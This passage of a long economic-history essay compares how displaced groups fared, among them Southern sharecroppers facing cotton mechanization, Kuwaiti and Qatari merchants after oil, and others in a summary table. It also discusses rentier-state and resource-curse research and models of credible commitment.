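The best evidence that departures could lead to mechanization comes from the Mississippi flood of 1927, twenty years before mechanical cotton pickers were on sale. The levees broke in 145 places, and water covered 26,000 square miles. Nearly half the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas went to Red Cross camps, which local planters effectively controlled. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back. Many families left for good after seeing how little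 the planters' protection was worth.

Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded and unflooded counties among 163 in the region. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14 per cent in a fully flooded county, relative to an unflooded one in the same state. Farm equipment was worth about the same in both groups in 1930, but by 1940 it was worth 46 to 81 per cent more in the flooded counties, depending on which other differences between counties were controlled for. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

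White newcomers roughly replaced the people who had left, so the population stayed about the same, but the planters had lost their cheap labour and did not welcome the change. Land values in the flooded counties did not jump, which suggests that nobody expected mechanized farming to be more profitable than the old system.

Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages, which drew workers away, and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. Grove and Heinicke later objected that if workers had been leaving faster than planters could replace them, planters should have had to pay more. Instead, the rate for picking 100 pounds of cotton fell by 31 per cent after inflation between 1949 and 1964.

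They estimate that cheaper machine harvesting accounts for about half or more of the decline in hand picking across twelve states. Higher wages outside farming account for at most 26 per cent, and for very little in the estimates they trust most. Hand picking also fell unusually fast in the four years when a federal programme called the Soil Bank paid farmers to take land out of cotton. In 1958 the programme removed 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier.

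These figures are approximate. Factory wages and cotton yields rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Soil Bank estimate includes anything else unusual about those four years, such as the very wet harvest of 1957. Pickers' daily earnings probably fell by less than 31 per cent, because they could pick more in a day as yields rose. Planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas also brought in more than 300,000 Mexican workers between 1948 and 1964, according to *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*, a paper for the Business History Conference. Planters called this a response to a labour shortage, but it also held pay down. Still, pay and the amount of cotton picked by hand fell together, which is hard to explain unless planters wanted fewer pickers.

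Workers' departures therefore seem to have encouraged mechanization before and during the Second World War, and machines then displaced many of those who remained. But the mechanical picker accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s, according to an earlier estimate by Heinicke that Grove and Heinicke cite.

### Did planters stop opposing welfare?

Alston and Ferrie argue that planters kept federal welfare out of the South because they needed a large, dependent workforce. Once mechanization ended that need, their representatives could allow welfare programmes to pass. Most of the new benefits would go to Northern cities, which might also encourage unwanted workers to leave.

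The timing fits fairly well. In 1964, committees dominated by Southerners approved both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, the centrepiece of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Phil Landrum, a Georgia Democrat, sponsored the Economic Opportunity Act in the House, and ten Southern senators voted for it.

The Food Stamp Act is weak evidence, though, because its supporters won some Southern votes by backing a cotton and wheat subsidy bill that the House passed the same day. Congress had also begun to extend Social Security to farm workers in 1950 and 1954, when people still picked most of the Delta's cotton by hand. And Johnson, a Texan, was unusually good at getting Southern votes.

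In 1969 President Nixon proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children. Southern opposition was strong even though machines by then picked nearly all the cotton, which suggests that planters' need for labour was not the only reason for it. *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger and Welfare in the Long 1960s* finds that even the moderates who helped to expand food stamps opposed guaranteed-income schemes. Representative Phil Landrum of Georgia complained that Nixon's plan would leave nobody to push wheelbarrows or press shirts. The bill passed the House twice but died in the Senate, where a Louisiana Democrat chaired the finance committee.

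Landrum's remark supports Alston and Ferrie's basic idea that employers of cheap labour resist welfare. But the South had many other low-wage employers by then, so mechanizing cotton weakened opposition to welfare without ending it.

### How Black Southerners won the vote

Grove and Heinicke suggest that mechanization helped the civil rights movement by reducing planters' interest in the old system of racial control. This may be true over the long run, but it doesn't explain much about who won the vote or when.

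Machines picked less than a tenth of Alabama's cotton until 1961. The Montgomery bus boycott had started in December 1955, and it succeeded partly because most of the city's bus passengers were Black. Mississippi mechanized years earlier, but in 1964 fewer than 7 per cent of its Black adults had managed to register to vote, compared with about 19 per cent in Alabama.

The planters who bought machines did not intend to share power. Jerome (2020) studied the Delta Council, a development organisation that planters used to promote mechanization after the war, and found that they wanted to modernise farming and keep segregation. Southern senators also resisted civil rights. Only one of the 22 from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act in June 1964, though ten Southern senators supported Johnson's anti-poverty bill a month later.

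Workers were also easier to punish once they were no longer needed. In 1962 Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on a Delta plantation for 18 years, tried to register to vote, and the owner ordered her to leave. That winter, during a voter registration drive, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped handing out the federal surplus food that thousands of poor families relied on. In 1965 farm workers in the Delta formed a union and struck for $1.25 an hour. Planters evicted strikers and kept farming with machines, herbicides and other workers.

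The civil rights movement instead gained leverage through lawsuits, shop boycotts and marches in front of television cameras. In March 1965 state troopers attacked marchers at Selma, Alabama, and the national outcry helped President Johnson get the Voting Rights Act through Congress that summer. The act suspended literacy tests and allowed the federal government to send officials to register voters. By 1967 about 60 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi had registered.

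Migration also helped, because people who could not vote in Mississippi could vote in Chicago or Detroit, and in a close election their votes could decide which party won Illinois or Michigan. Mechanization added to this voting strength by pushing some workers north, but migrants had been building it since the First World War.

### Those who left and those who stayed

About six million Black Americans left the South between 1916 and 1970. Lazonick and colleagues report that 89 per cent of the Black population lived there in 1910 and less than 55 per cent by the late 1960s. Many migrants found factory work that paid much more than they could earn in cotton. But they competed mainly with Black workers already in the North and lowered those workers' pay. Chapel studied the people who stayed in the South and finds signs that out-migration improved their prospects, perhaps because Southern employers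 had to treat their remaining workers better.

Sharecroppers who left the South in the 1950s and 1960s faced worse job prospects than earlier migrants had. Detroit lost about 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, as carmakers automated and moved plants out of the city. Landlords, lenders and white neighbours kept Black families out of many suburbs where the new jobs were.

The people who stayed in the Delta were often the oldest or the least educated. In February 1967 the federal minimum wage first covered some farm workers, at $1 an hour, and many planters responded by replacing their remaining weeders with chemicals. Two months later, senators visiting the Delta met families who had almost nothing to eat. Food stamps did not reach the poorest, because until the late 1970s most families had to pay part of the cost. According to a History News Network article, planters and politicians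 blamed these conditions on market forces that no government could change. Yet the government was paying planters large sums. James Eastland, a Mississippi senator who opposed civil rights laws, received more than $100,000 a year in farm payments for his plantation in the late 1960s.

Elsewhere in the South, the new laws opened jobs to Black workers. South Carolina's textile mills, which had hired almost none for production work before the mid-1960s, began to hire them in large numbers. Across the country, the share of Black Americans in poverty fell from 55 per cent in 1959 to 32 per cent in 1969, helped by a strong economy and higher Social Security benefits. By 2000 Mississippi had nearly 900 Black elected officials, more than any other state. But voting rights did not bring back the lost work, and the Delta is still one of the poorest parts of the country.

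### Willhelm's warning

In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), the sociologist Sidney Willhelm expected much worse. He argued that white Americans had always oppressed Black people but had needed their labour, and that automation was ending that need. He thought equal rights would do little for people who could not sell their labour. He compared Black Americans to Native Americans, whose land the settlers had wanted but whose labour they had mostly done without. He returned to the subject in *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* (1986), subtitled "A Prelude to Genocide?"

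For about fifteen years the figures increasingly fit his argument. Factories closed in the cities where migrants had settled, and Black unemployment averaged 19.5 per cent in 1983. But the unemployment rate fell below 5 per cent in April 2023, and the Black poverty rate that year was about 18 per cent. Automation had removed particular jobs, but employers in hospitals, offices, warehouses and government kept hiring.

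His political forecast was less accurate. In 1982, when Black unemployment was near its peak, Congress renewed and strengthened the Voting Rights Act, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a group's rights depend on its labor being needed. The Supreme Court weakened the act in 2013, but not because demand for Black workers had fallen.

Willhelm was most accurate about young men with little education. By 2008 about one in nine Black men aged 20 to 34 was in prison or jail, and the official unemployment rate does not count prisoners. Much of this imprisonment resulted from harsher sentencing and drug laws that legislators chose to pass. But the men most likely to go to prison were also those whose chances of factory work had fallen furthest.

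## How Gulf merchants lost their hold over rulers after oil

The merchants of Kuwait and Qatar supplied their rulers with money until oil revenue replaced it, much as sharecroppers supplied labour that planters eventually replaced with machines. But Kuwait's leading merchants, unlike the sharecroppers, grew richer after the change.

### When the ruler lived on the merchants' money

Kuwait had almost no farmland, so its people lived by fishing, pearling, shipbuilding and trade. According to *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait* (Nosova, 2016), the families who settled there in the eighteenth century chose one family, the Al Sabah, to handle politics and defence while the others provided the town's income. The ruler depended on the merchants for customs dues, taxes and loans, and he consulted them on important decisions, including whether to go to war.

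Merchants could also leave. A pearl merchant who moved to another port took many of his workers with him, and the ruler lost the revenue. In 1909, after Sheikh Mubarak raised customs duties and imposed new taxes, several leading merchants left for Qatar and Bahrain. Mubarak cancelled the new taxes and wrote to them personally to invite them back.

By the 1930s the merchants were weaker. Japanese cultured pearls had ruined the pearl trade, and a Saudi embargo had cut off customers inland. The ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, had signed an oil concession in 1934 and was keeping up to 80 per cent of the payments for himself. Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait’s Majlis Movement* lists the opposition's other complaints, including corrupt courts and poor schooling.

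In June 1938 the leading families elected a Legislative Assembly of fifteen members, headed by Ahmad's cousin and rival, Abdullah al-Salim. In six months it reformed the country's finances, schools and health care. Then it tried to take control of the oil income, and Ahmad dissolved it. A few months later he closed its successor too, and one person died in the clashes that followed.

The assembly had no Shia members, and many Shia and bedouin stayed loyal to the ruler. Alebrahim (2021) argues in *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* that historians have paid too much attention to merchants and sheikhs and neglected the other groups involved. This seems right, since the merchants were asking for a share of power for themselves and had few allies when Ahmad moved against them.

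### A trade of power for wealth

Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The standard account of how this affected the merchants is Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990). In the last chapter, *Conclusion*, Crystal argues that oil revenue freed rulers from having to tax their people, and so from depending on the merchants. The merchants gave up formal political influence and the rulers guaranteed their economic survival, which Crystal calls "a trade of power for wealth". The arrangement was tacit, unlike the dockworkers' signed agreement of 1960.

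In 1951 Kuwait negotiated a half share of oil profits, and its revenue rose from 7.5 million Kuwaiti dinars that year to nearly 35 million the next (a dinar was worth about £1 when Kuwait introduced it in 1961). At first most merchants got little of this money. Five British firms took nearly all the development contracts, and members of the ruling family took over 60 per cent of what the state paid for land.

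That changed under Abdullah al-Salim, who had headed the 1938 assembly and became ruler in 1950. From 1953 the five British firms had to compete for some contracts, which gave more merchants a chance to partner with foreign companies. A 1960 law required foreign businesses to have a local agent or a Kuwaiti partner owning at least 51 per cent. An agent could earn a commission for doing little more than signing the contract. Kuwait has since added exceptions, but Oxford Business Group still describes the requirement as the general rule.

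Land purchases were the most direct payment. According to the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies' (2023) summary of a lecture by the political scientist Ghanim Alnajjar, members of the ruling family had been handing out common land by gift deed until Abdullah stopped this in 1954 by nationalising state land. The state also bought private plots for roads and new buildings at highly inflated prices. Owners could not refuse to sell, but they could appeal for more money. Merchants were about 15 per cent of the beneficiaries in 1953 and 79 per cent in 1961. Between 1952 and 1982 they received 783 million dinars, while the ruling family received 339 million.

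Abdullah also paid his relatives generous allowances to stay out of business, but this part of the bargain did not last. When Nosova counted board seats at companies listed on the Kuwait stock exchange in the 2010s, the Al Sabah held 38, more than any merchant family. Still, about 50 families held 46 per cent of the seats, and many of those families had been prominent before oil.

The merchants' wealth now depended on the state. When an unofficial stock market collapsed in 1982, leaving about $92 billion in debts, the government had to rescue investors, as it had in 1977 and would again after 2008. One businessman told Nosova, "you are under the mercy of the government". For this reason, Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues (2016) thought Gulf business elites were unlikely to push for political reform.

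### Why Qatar's merchants got less

Qatar had only about 27,000 settled inhabitants at the start of the twentieth century, and its port was insignificant compared with Kuwait's. A Library of Congress country study names two important merchant families, the Darwish and the Al Mana, who gave the ruler loans and advice in return for monopolies. The Darwish then made huge profits as the oil company's only supplier of labour, housing and water. The family lost that monopoly after a 1956 strike in which workers and small merchants targeted the head of the family, among others. By then the ruler had oil money and no longer needed the merchants' loans.

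Qatar's merchants got some protection from laws of the 1960s, which let only Qataris own land and required companies to be at least 51 per cent Qatari-owned. But the ruling family, the Al Thani, stayed in business and competed for contracts. The family took between a third and a half of the country's oil revenue in 1971. In the following years, new laws limited merchants' prices and profits.

Crystal (1990) attributes the difference between Kuwait and Qatar to the weakness of Qatar's merchants before oil. The comparison is useful because both countries had lived on pearls, were under British protection and began exporting oil in the 1940s. But it covers only two countries, and Qatar's ruling family, the Al Thani, was unusually large and quarrelsome, so its demands may have left less for anyone else.

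### Did Kuwait's merchants leave politics?

Nosova disputes the claim that Gulf merchants lost their hold over rulers after oil. Merchants held almost half the seats in the body that drafted Kuwait's 1962 constitution, and one of them, Abdulaziz al-Saqr, was the first speaker of the National Assembly. They had also financed the Arab nationalist movement, which drew about 20,000 people onto the streets in 1959. In 1989 merchants joined a campaign to reopen the assembly, which the emir, Kuwait's ruler, had closed. During the protests of 2011, however, they mostly sided with the government. Nosova argues that merchants oppose the ruler when he threatens the assembly, and support him when other groups use it to attack merchants' privileges.

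MERIP's *Class and State in Kuwait* (1985) adds that four old clans supplied two-thirds of cabinet members in the 1960s and 1970s. These posts are weaker evidence of independence because the ruler chose the cabinet.

I think Crystal overstates how far the merchants withdrew but is right that they lost their hold over the ruler. In 1909 a few merchants could make him back down by sailing away, but after 1951 their departure would hardly have affected his income. They kept their seats and their access to the palace, and Abdullah had reasons to keep them content. He had old ties to them, needed allies against other sheikhs, and in 1961 faced an Iraqi claim to the whole country.

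### Jobs for citizens, work for foreigners

Oil money also reached ordinary citizens. When Kuwait joined the United Nations in 1963, Time's *Middle East* reported that the country collected almost no taxes and spent ten times as much per head as Britain on services such as medical care and education. The government subsidised essential goods and created well-paid public jobs for any citizen who could not find private work.

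Foreigners did most of the manual work. MERIP reports that by 1980 they made up 98 per cent of labourers and service workers in trade and more than 99 per cent in construction. They could not own homes, and the authorities could deport them without appeal, as Time's *Toward A New Kuwait* describes. In July 1978 some 2,000 Indian construction workers went on strike for higher pay. When managers refused, the workers rioted, and the police suppressed them by force. About a third of Kuwait's 4.4 million residents are now citizens, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kuwait Country Commercial Guide*.

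The foreign workers Kuwait's economy most needed had the fewest rights, while citizens received an income that depended very little on their own work. The government seems to have rewarded political usefulness more than economic usefulness. Between 1981 and 1983 it cut welfare payments by more than 18 per cent in two districts with many foreign workers, and raised them by about 11.5 per cent in three bedouin districts whose voters it was courting.

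### An assembly the emir could close

Kuwait's constitution made natural resources the property of the state and obliged the government to provide welfare. It also gave the elected National Assembly power to pass laws and question ministers. In 1965 the assembly refused to ratify the government's royalty agreement with the oil companies.

Kuwait's rulers closed the National Assembly in 1976 and again in 1986, and each time it eventually returned. In May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and the cabinet took over the assembly's powers.

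The restrictions have since grown. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld a law suspending the assembly's internal rules, according to Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026). In August a decree took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for election, as Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported. The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the changes also widened the grounds for revoking citizenship. In September Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced many former members of the assembly to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

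Kuwait's emir receives oil revenue whether or not the assembly is sitting, so he does not face the difficulty that English kings had in raising taxes after they dismissed Parliament.

### The theory of the rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for countries, such as Iran, whose governments were funded mainly by payments from abroad. In the theory that grew from this, a government with oil income can do without taxes, and people who pay no taxes have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to get one. The government can also use the money to buy support or pay for police. A recent argument called the intelligence curse extends this theory to income from AI.

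Kuwait fits the theory only partly. Yom, in *Kuwaiti Exceptionalism Under Siege*, calls it an example of rentierism, yet for decades it had the most powerful elected assembly in the Gulf. Okruhlik (1999) notes that opposition arose in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain despite the oil money, and argues that what matters is how rulers choose to spend it. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, many observers predicted danger for Gulf regimes, but Moore notes that the political effects were fairly mild. Kuwait's savings may be part of the reason, since foreign investments already provided more than 27 per cent of its public revenue in 1980.

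### Does oil hinder democracy?

Michael Ross tested the theory across countries in 2001. Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. In simplified form, the main model was:

democracy score = a + b × (oil exports as a share of GDP, five years earlier) + c × (other mineral exports, five years earlier) + other factors

The score ran from 0 to 10, and the other factors included income and the country's earlier score. Ross found that b was clearly negative, so countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar ones. This was also true outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports and other commodities did not, which suggests that exports as such were not the cause.

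Ross also tested three explanations and found some support for each. Oil governments might use low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for democracy, they might spend more on security forces, or oil wealth might fail to bring the education and varied jobs that usually help people to organise.

This method is weak because it mostly compares different countries with one another. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain why Saudi Arabia is not a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, therefore compared each country with itself over time. They built much longer historical series, including the share of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals, and did not find that countries became less democratic as that share rose. In later work they also compared resource-rich countries with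 neighbours that lacked resources, to estimate how the resource-rich countries' politics might have developed without those resources, and again found no resource curse.

Their method answers the objection about Denmark, but it works poorly for countries like Qatar. Qatar was an autocracy before oil and still is, so comparing the country before and after oil reveals very little. Comparing it with neighbours helps only if they show what would have happened without oil. Jordan and Morocco have little oil and their kings still hold most of the power, which is some evidence against blaming oil for monarchy in the Gulf.

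In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo using the same data and models, but allowed the effect of oil to differ between periods. They accepted that there might have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. They attributed the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept much of the profit until then. Kuwait fits this reasoning but not the dates, because its ruler was already receiving half the profits in 1951.

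The reply is convincing about timing, but it changes what the curse means. Many countries without oil became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, and oil-rich autocracies mostly did not. Oil seems to have helped existing autocrats survive, which is different from turning democracies into autocracies. But in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O’Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

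### Norway had a parliament first

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and all women in 1913. It found its first large oil field in 1969. Oil revenue therefore went to a government that voters could remove, and parliament decided how to use it. The state taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and puts its oil income into a fund it set up in 1990. Under a 2001 rule, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year.

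Norway and Kuwait differ more in who controlled the oil revenue when it arrived than in whether they saved it. Kuwait opened an investment board in London in 1953, 37 years before Norway's fund, and Alnajjar calls it the world's first sovereign wealth fund. But Kuwait's first elected assembly was a few months old when it tried to take charge of the oil income, and the ruler could still close it.

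Other cases support the idea that established institutions help. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped make them rich. They also mention Venezuela, where oil arguably paid for decades of democracy. That democracy began in 1958, long after oil production, and later gave way to authoritarian rule.

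Norway's parliament does not deserve all the credit, because the country was also prosperous and had other industries. Its government also still needed its people's work. Norwegians kept paying high taxes on their wages and spending, which gave them a hold over the state that Kuwait's merchants had lost.

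## What explains the different outcomes

A good explanation has to cover both Kuwait's merchants, who lost their function in about five years and grew richer, and Britain's handloom weavers, who lost theirs over about forty years and sank into poverty. In the table below, "dockworkers" means those on the US Pacific coast and "Gulf merchants" means those of Kuwait, because these are the best-documented examples of each group.

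| Group | Function lost | What replaced it | Years taken | Leverage | Terms received | Later income, prestige and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocracy | Governing the country and counties | Salaried officials, elected councils, a wider electorate | About 60 (1850s–1911) | Veto in the Lords, later only delay | Payment for army commissions and Irish land; some Lords seats until 2026 | Peers stayed rich, though many gentry did not; titles survive; power gone |
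| Samurai | Fighting, and a hereditary claim to office | Conscript army, central government | 8 (1868–76) | Threat of revolt; skills the state needed | Bonds worth nearly half a year's national income | Most lost income; their sons took many top posts |
| Chinese scholars | Staffing the bureaucracy | Modern schools | Under 2 (1904–05) | Little before the decision | Old titles kept; a few new ones | Most untraced; local gentry kept some power |
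| German master craftsmen | Making goods and training under guild rules | Open entry to trades, then factories | About 60 (1810–73) | Organisation and votes | Control of training from 1908 and of entry from 1935 | Income varied by trade; certificate kept its prestige; strong lobby |
| Handloom weavers | Weaving cloth | Power loom | About 40 (1820–60) | Petitions and riots | None beyond poor relief | Pay collapsed; the trade vanished before most working men could vote |
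| Dockworkers | Loading loose cargo | Containers and other machines | 17 (1960–77) | Strikes along a whole coast | Retirement money, wage guarantee, no layoffs | Fewer jobs, very high pay, a union that is still strong |
| Sharecroppers | Growing and picking cotton | Tractors, then mechanical pickers | About 35 (1933–69) | Leaving | None | Many migrants earned more; many who stayed were poor; Black Southerners won the vote |
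| Gulf merchants | Revenue and loans for the ruler | Oil income | 5 (1946–51) | Old ties, money, political friends | Contracts, agency rights, inflated prices for land | Richer and still prominent, but with no hold over the ruler |

### Disruption and allies

The power to disrupt explains why the dockworkers got good terms and why the weavers and sharecroppers got none. Disruption seems to win the best terms when somebody can promise to end it. Harry Bridges could offer employers a working port, and Viscount Cranborne could offer ministers a cooperative House of Lords. The Swing rioters and the weavers who smashed looms in 1826 did a lot of damage, but they had no leader who could call them off in return for money.

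Economists' models often define disruption too narrowly. *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (Acemoglu, 2026), for example, assumes that poor people without votes have only one source of influence, the threat of revolution. Most of the groups that won good terms used milder forms of disruption. Merchants could sail away, tenants could withhold rent and dockworkers could refuse to unload ships.

Two cases fit poorly with the idea that groups got better terms when they could threaten the state. Kuwait's merchants could threaten very little after 1951, yet the state kept buying their land at inflated prices. China's examination candidates got almost nothing, although the places where they had lost most later produced more revolutionaries. That danger became clear only after the court had decided to abolish the examinations, too late to improve the candidates' terms.

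Political allies help explain the outcome in Kuwait, where the ruler wanted the merchants' support against other sheikhs. They explain the German craftsmen's outcome even better, and they also helped Irish landlords, who had friends in the House of Lords. Allies were most generous when someone else paid, as customers did for the German master's certificate. The weavers had allies too, but John Fielden and John Maxwell could only get them a committee, not a majority. The samurai fit this explanation less well, because the government was full of samurai and still cut the income of most of their class.

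### Wealth, schooling, speed and timing

Wealth and schooling explain how people fared afterwards better than they explain the terms they got. British peers had property that did not depend on holding office. Samurai sons had an education that the new ministries wanted, and Kuwaiti merchants had the capital and contacts to become agents for foreign firms. The Chinese scholars are a partial exception, because they had spent years on a kind of learning that the court had just devalued. Dockworkers and German masters do not fit the pattern at all, because they had little they could take elsewhere and did well by defending a place in their old trade.

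Whether a group kept recruiting seems to have mattered more than how quickly it lost its function. The scholars, the samurai and the merchants all lost their functions within a decade, with very different results, while the weavers and sharecroppers had much longer and still did badly. A slow decline is gentle only if new people stop joining. Newcomers kept crowding into weaving while pay was collapsing, whereas the union and employers on the Pacific docks restricted hiring and let the workforce shrink as older men retired.

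Keeping some leverage after a bargain looks more valuable than bargaining early. An early bargain did help the Irish landlords, who sold their land while the House of Lords still had its veto. It also helped the Pacific dockworkers in 1960, though they sold their working rules before anyone knew what containers would be worth. But other groups did well much later. German master craftsmen won most of their protection decades after losing their guilds, Kuwait's merchants got their money after the oil had arrived, and British dockers received their largest payments when hardly any of them were left. The Pacific dockworkers' union gave up its wage guarantee in 1966 and won it back in 1972 because it could still close the ports.

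So disruption and allies do most to explain the terms, while wealth and schooling do most to explain later incomes. Neither pair explains both.

### What made promises last

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome. In principle, then, a group that stands in the way of a profitable change can always be bought out, because the gain is larger than the group's loss. In *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, Acemoglu (2003) argues that such deals often fail in politics because the state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the state. Rulers cannot bind themselves not to misuse the power they keep, and if they give it up, they cannot make their successors pay them because they no longer have the means to enforce the deal. The hereditary peers of 1999 were in much the same position.

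The commitment problem explains why some deals broke down and why people were afraid to make others, but it does not explain what happened to the weavers, because nobody needed their consent.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built the best-known model of how a promise can become credible. A rich elite rules, and the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. In those years the elite can either pay the poor or give them the vote. If it merely pays, the payments stop as soon as the danger passes. If it gives them the vote, they can tax the rich every year. Rearranging the model's equations gives the value of payments without a vote, measured in years of payment:

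value = [1 − β(1 − q)] ÷ (1 − β)

Here q is the chance of a threat in any later year, and β is the value today of one unit paid next year. Suppose β is 0.95. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, payments without a vote are worth 2.9 years' payments today, while payments secured by a vote are worth 20. If the poor can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, payments without a vote are worth 16.2.

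This implies that an elite facing frequent threats has less need to share power, because people expect the threat to return and so believe the elite will keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of its time, built a welfare state. The example is imperfect, since German men could already vote for the Reichstag, though the Reichstag did not choose the government. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the paper in 2018, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, notes that the correction concerned this formal result. The exact point at which an elite no longer needs to share power is therefore less certain than the general argument about promises.

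The Pacific dockworkers fit the model's case of a group that can threaten often. They could strike at every contract renewal, and employers kept paying them without giving them any share in running the companies. A group that expects to be strong only once needs something more durable than payments. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) later explained this in terms of institutions, which determine who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits today.

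An institution works as a commitment only if the people it restrains cannot abolish it. The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but that assumption failed in two of the cases. Kuwait's emirs have closed the National Assembly three times. Southern states took the vote away from most Black men around 1900, and federal officials had to restore it in the 1960s.

The samurai bonds are a different kind of exception. The samurai posed no military threat after 1877, but the government still finished repaying the bonds on schedule in 1906. The most likely reason is that other people had come to depend on them. Banks had used many of the bonds as capital, so a default would have damaged the new banking system and the government's own credit. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) argues more generally that elites may protect other people's property to encourage investment,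 and not only because they fear a revolution.

### Elites who write their own protection

Departing rulers often try to solve the problem by writing the rules themselves. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) found that 66 per cent of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited a constitution designed under dictatorship. Such constitutions may reserve seats for the old elite, grant it immunity from prosecution, tilt the electoral system in its favour or require very large majorities for any amendment. In South Africa, the transition deal of the 1990s temporarily protected the jobs of the mostly white soldiers, police and civil servants. In Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands, elites secured proportional representation, which limited their likely losses, before all men could vote.

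These arrangements are fairly durable. Albertus and Menaldo counted 80 periods of democracy under an inherited constitution. In 22 of them, nobody had amended the constitution by 2006, and in another eight, the country returned to dictatorship before anyone amended it. Politicians made some change in the other 50, but only a dozen constitutions received major amendments that weakened the old elite.

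Democracies changed constitutions inherited from a dictatorship at a 156 per cent higher rate once the former dictator had died. An economic slump made change more likely only after his death. The deaths of caretaker leaders, who had held office briefly to organise elections, made no difference. Albertus and Menaldo think the old guard finds it harder to coordinate without its leader, and that its successors have less to fear from reform because they committed none of the old regime's crimes.

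The finding calls for caution because the measure counts minor amendments as well as major ones, and the results are somewhat weaker with major ones alone. Much else has also changed by the time a dictator dies, though the analysis allows for general trends over time. Chile removed its appointed senators in 2005, while Augusto Pinochet was still alive.

Still, protection in the eight cases also often lasts about as long as the people who negotiated it. New York's dock employers paid a closed list of men until they retired. The life peerages of 2026 will end when their holders die. Such promises cost less every year as claimants die, so later governments and employers have less reason to break them, but they leave the next generation with nothing.

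### Bonds, pensions, licences and seats

People who receive bonds can sell them and need not stay organised to collect the interest, which is why the samurai's bonds outlasted their power by almost thirty years. The main danger is inflation, which hurt both the samurai and any French guild masters who kept their refunds in paper money. The Satsuma rebels also wanted, among other things, a say in government, which bonds did not give the samurai.

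A pension or income guarantee suits people who live on wages because they cannot lose it in a bad investment, the way some samurai lost their bonds. Its value depends on where the money comes from, which is why payments to New York dockworkers lasted while the American coal miners' fund ran short.

A licence costs the treasury almost nothing, so German governments of very different kinds were willing to grant one. Everyone who has spent years earning a master's certificate also has a reason to keep it compulsory, which may be why it became compulsory again in some trades in 2020. But a licence only keeps out rivals in the same trade, so it could not protect German weavers from factories.

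A seat in a legislature gives its holder a say in decisions about their remaining privileges. Hereditary peers used their last months in the Lords to get life peerages for about a third of them. But someone more powerful can remove the seats, as the Commons did in Britain and the emir did in Kuwait. Japan's old lords had both bonds and, from 1890, seats in the House of Peers. They ended up more secure than the foot soldiers, who had kept a much larger share of their old stipends but had nothing else.

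A bond that many other people also hold is probably the safest of the four for a group that expects to lose all its leverage, provided the currency is stable. A seat is worth more to a group that can still make trouble if it loses the seat.

### Who rebels

Poverty alone does not reliably predict who rebels. The samurai of Satsuma had the most generous bonds in Japan. China's examination candidates were better educated than almost anyone around them. Sharecroppers were poorer than either group, but they faced planters' violence if they resisted, and millions of people left the South.

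Rebels had usually lost something they had counted on and had few alternatives. Threshing machines caused less rioting where labourers could look for work in a nearby manufacturing town. Organisation also mattered. The loss of examination places had a weaker effect on rebellion in Chinese prefectures where dialect divisions made it harder to organise. Even so, very few of the people who lost out took up arms.

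Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, offers a reason why revolts tend to come soon after a loss or not at all. In the model, people compare their lives with what they are used to. A sharp fall in living standards makes them willing to take risks, but they gradually get used to being poorer and the chance of revolt passes. The length of this period in years is roughly:

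k ≈ (1 ÷ γ) × ln(Δ ÷ ε)

Here γ is how fast people adapt, Δ is the size of the loss, and ε is the smallest loss that would still make people fight. Studies of happiness suggest that half the effect of a loss wears off in 1.4 to 3.1 years. Ova estimates that a chance of revolution then lasts about four to nine years, which holds if Δ is about seven times ε.

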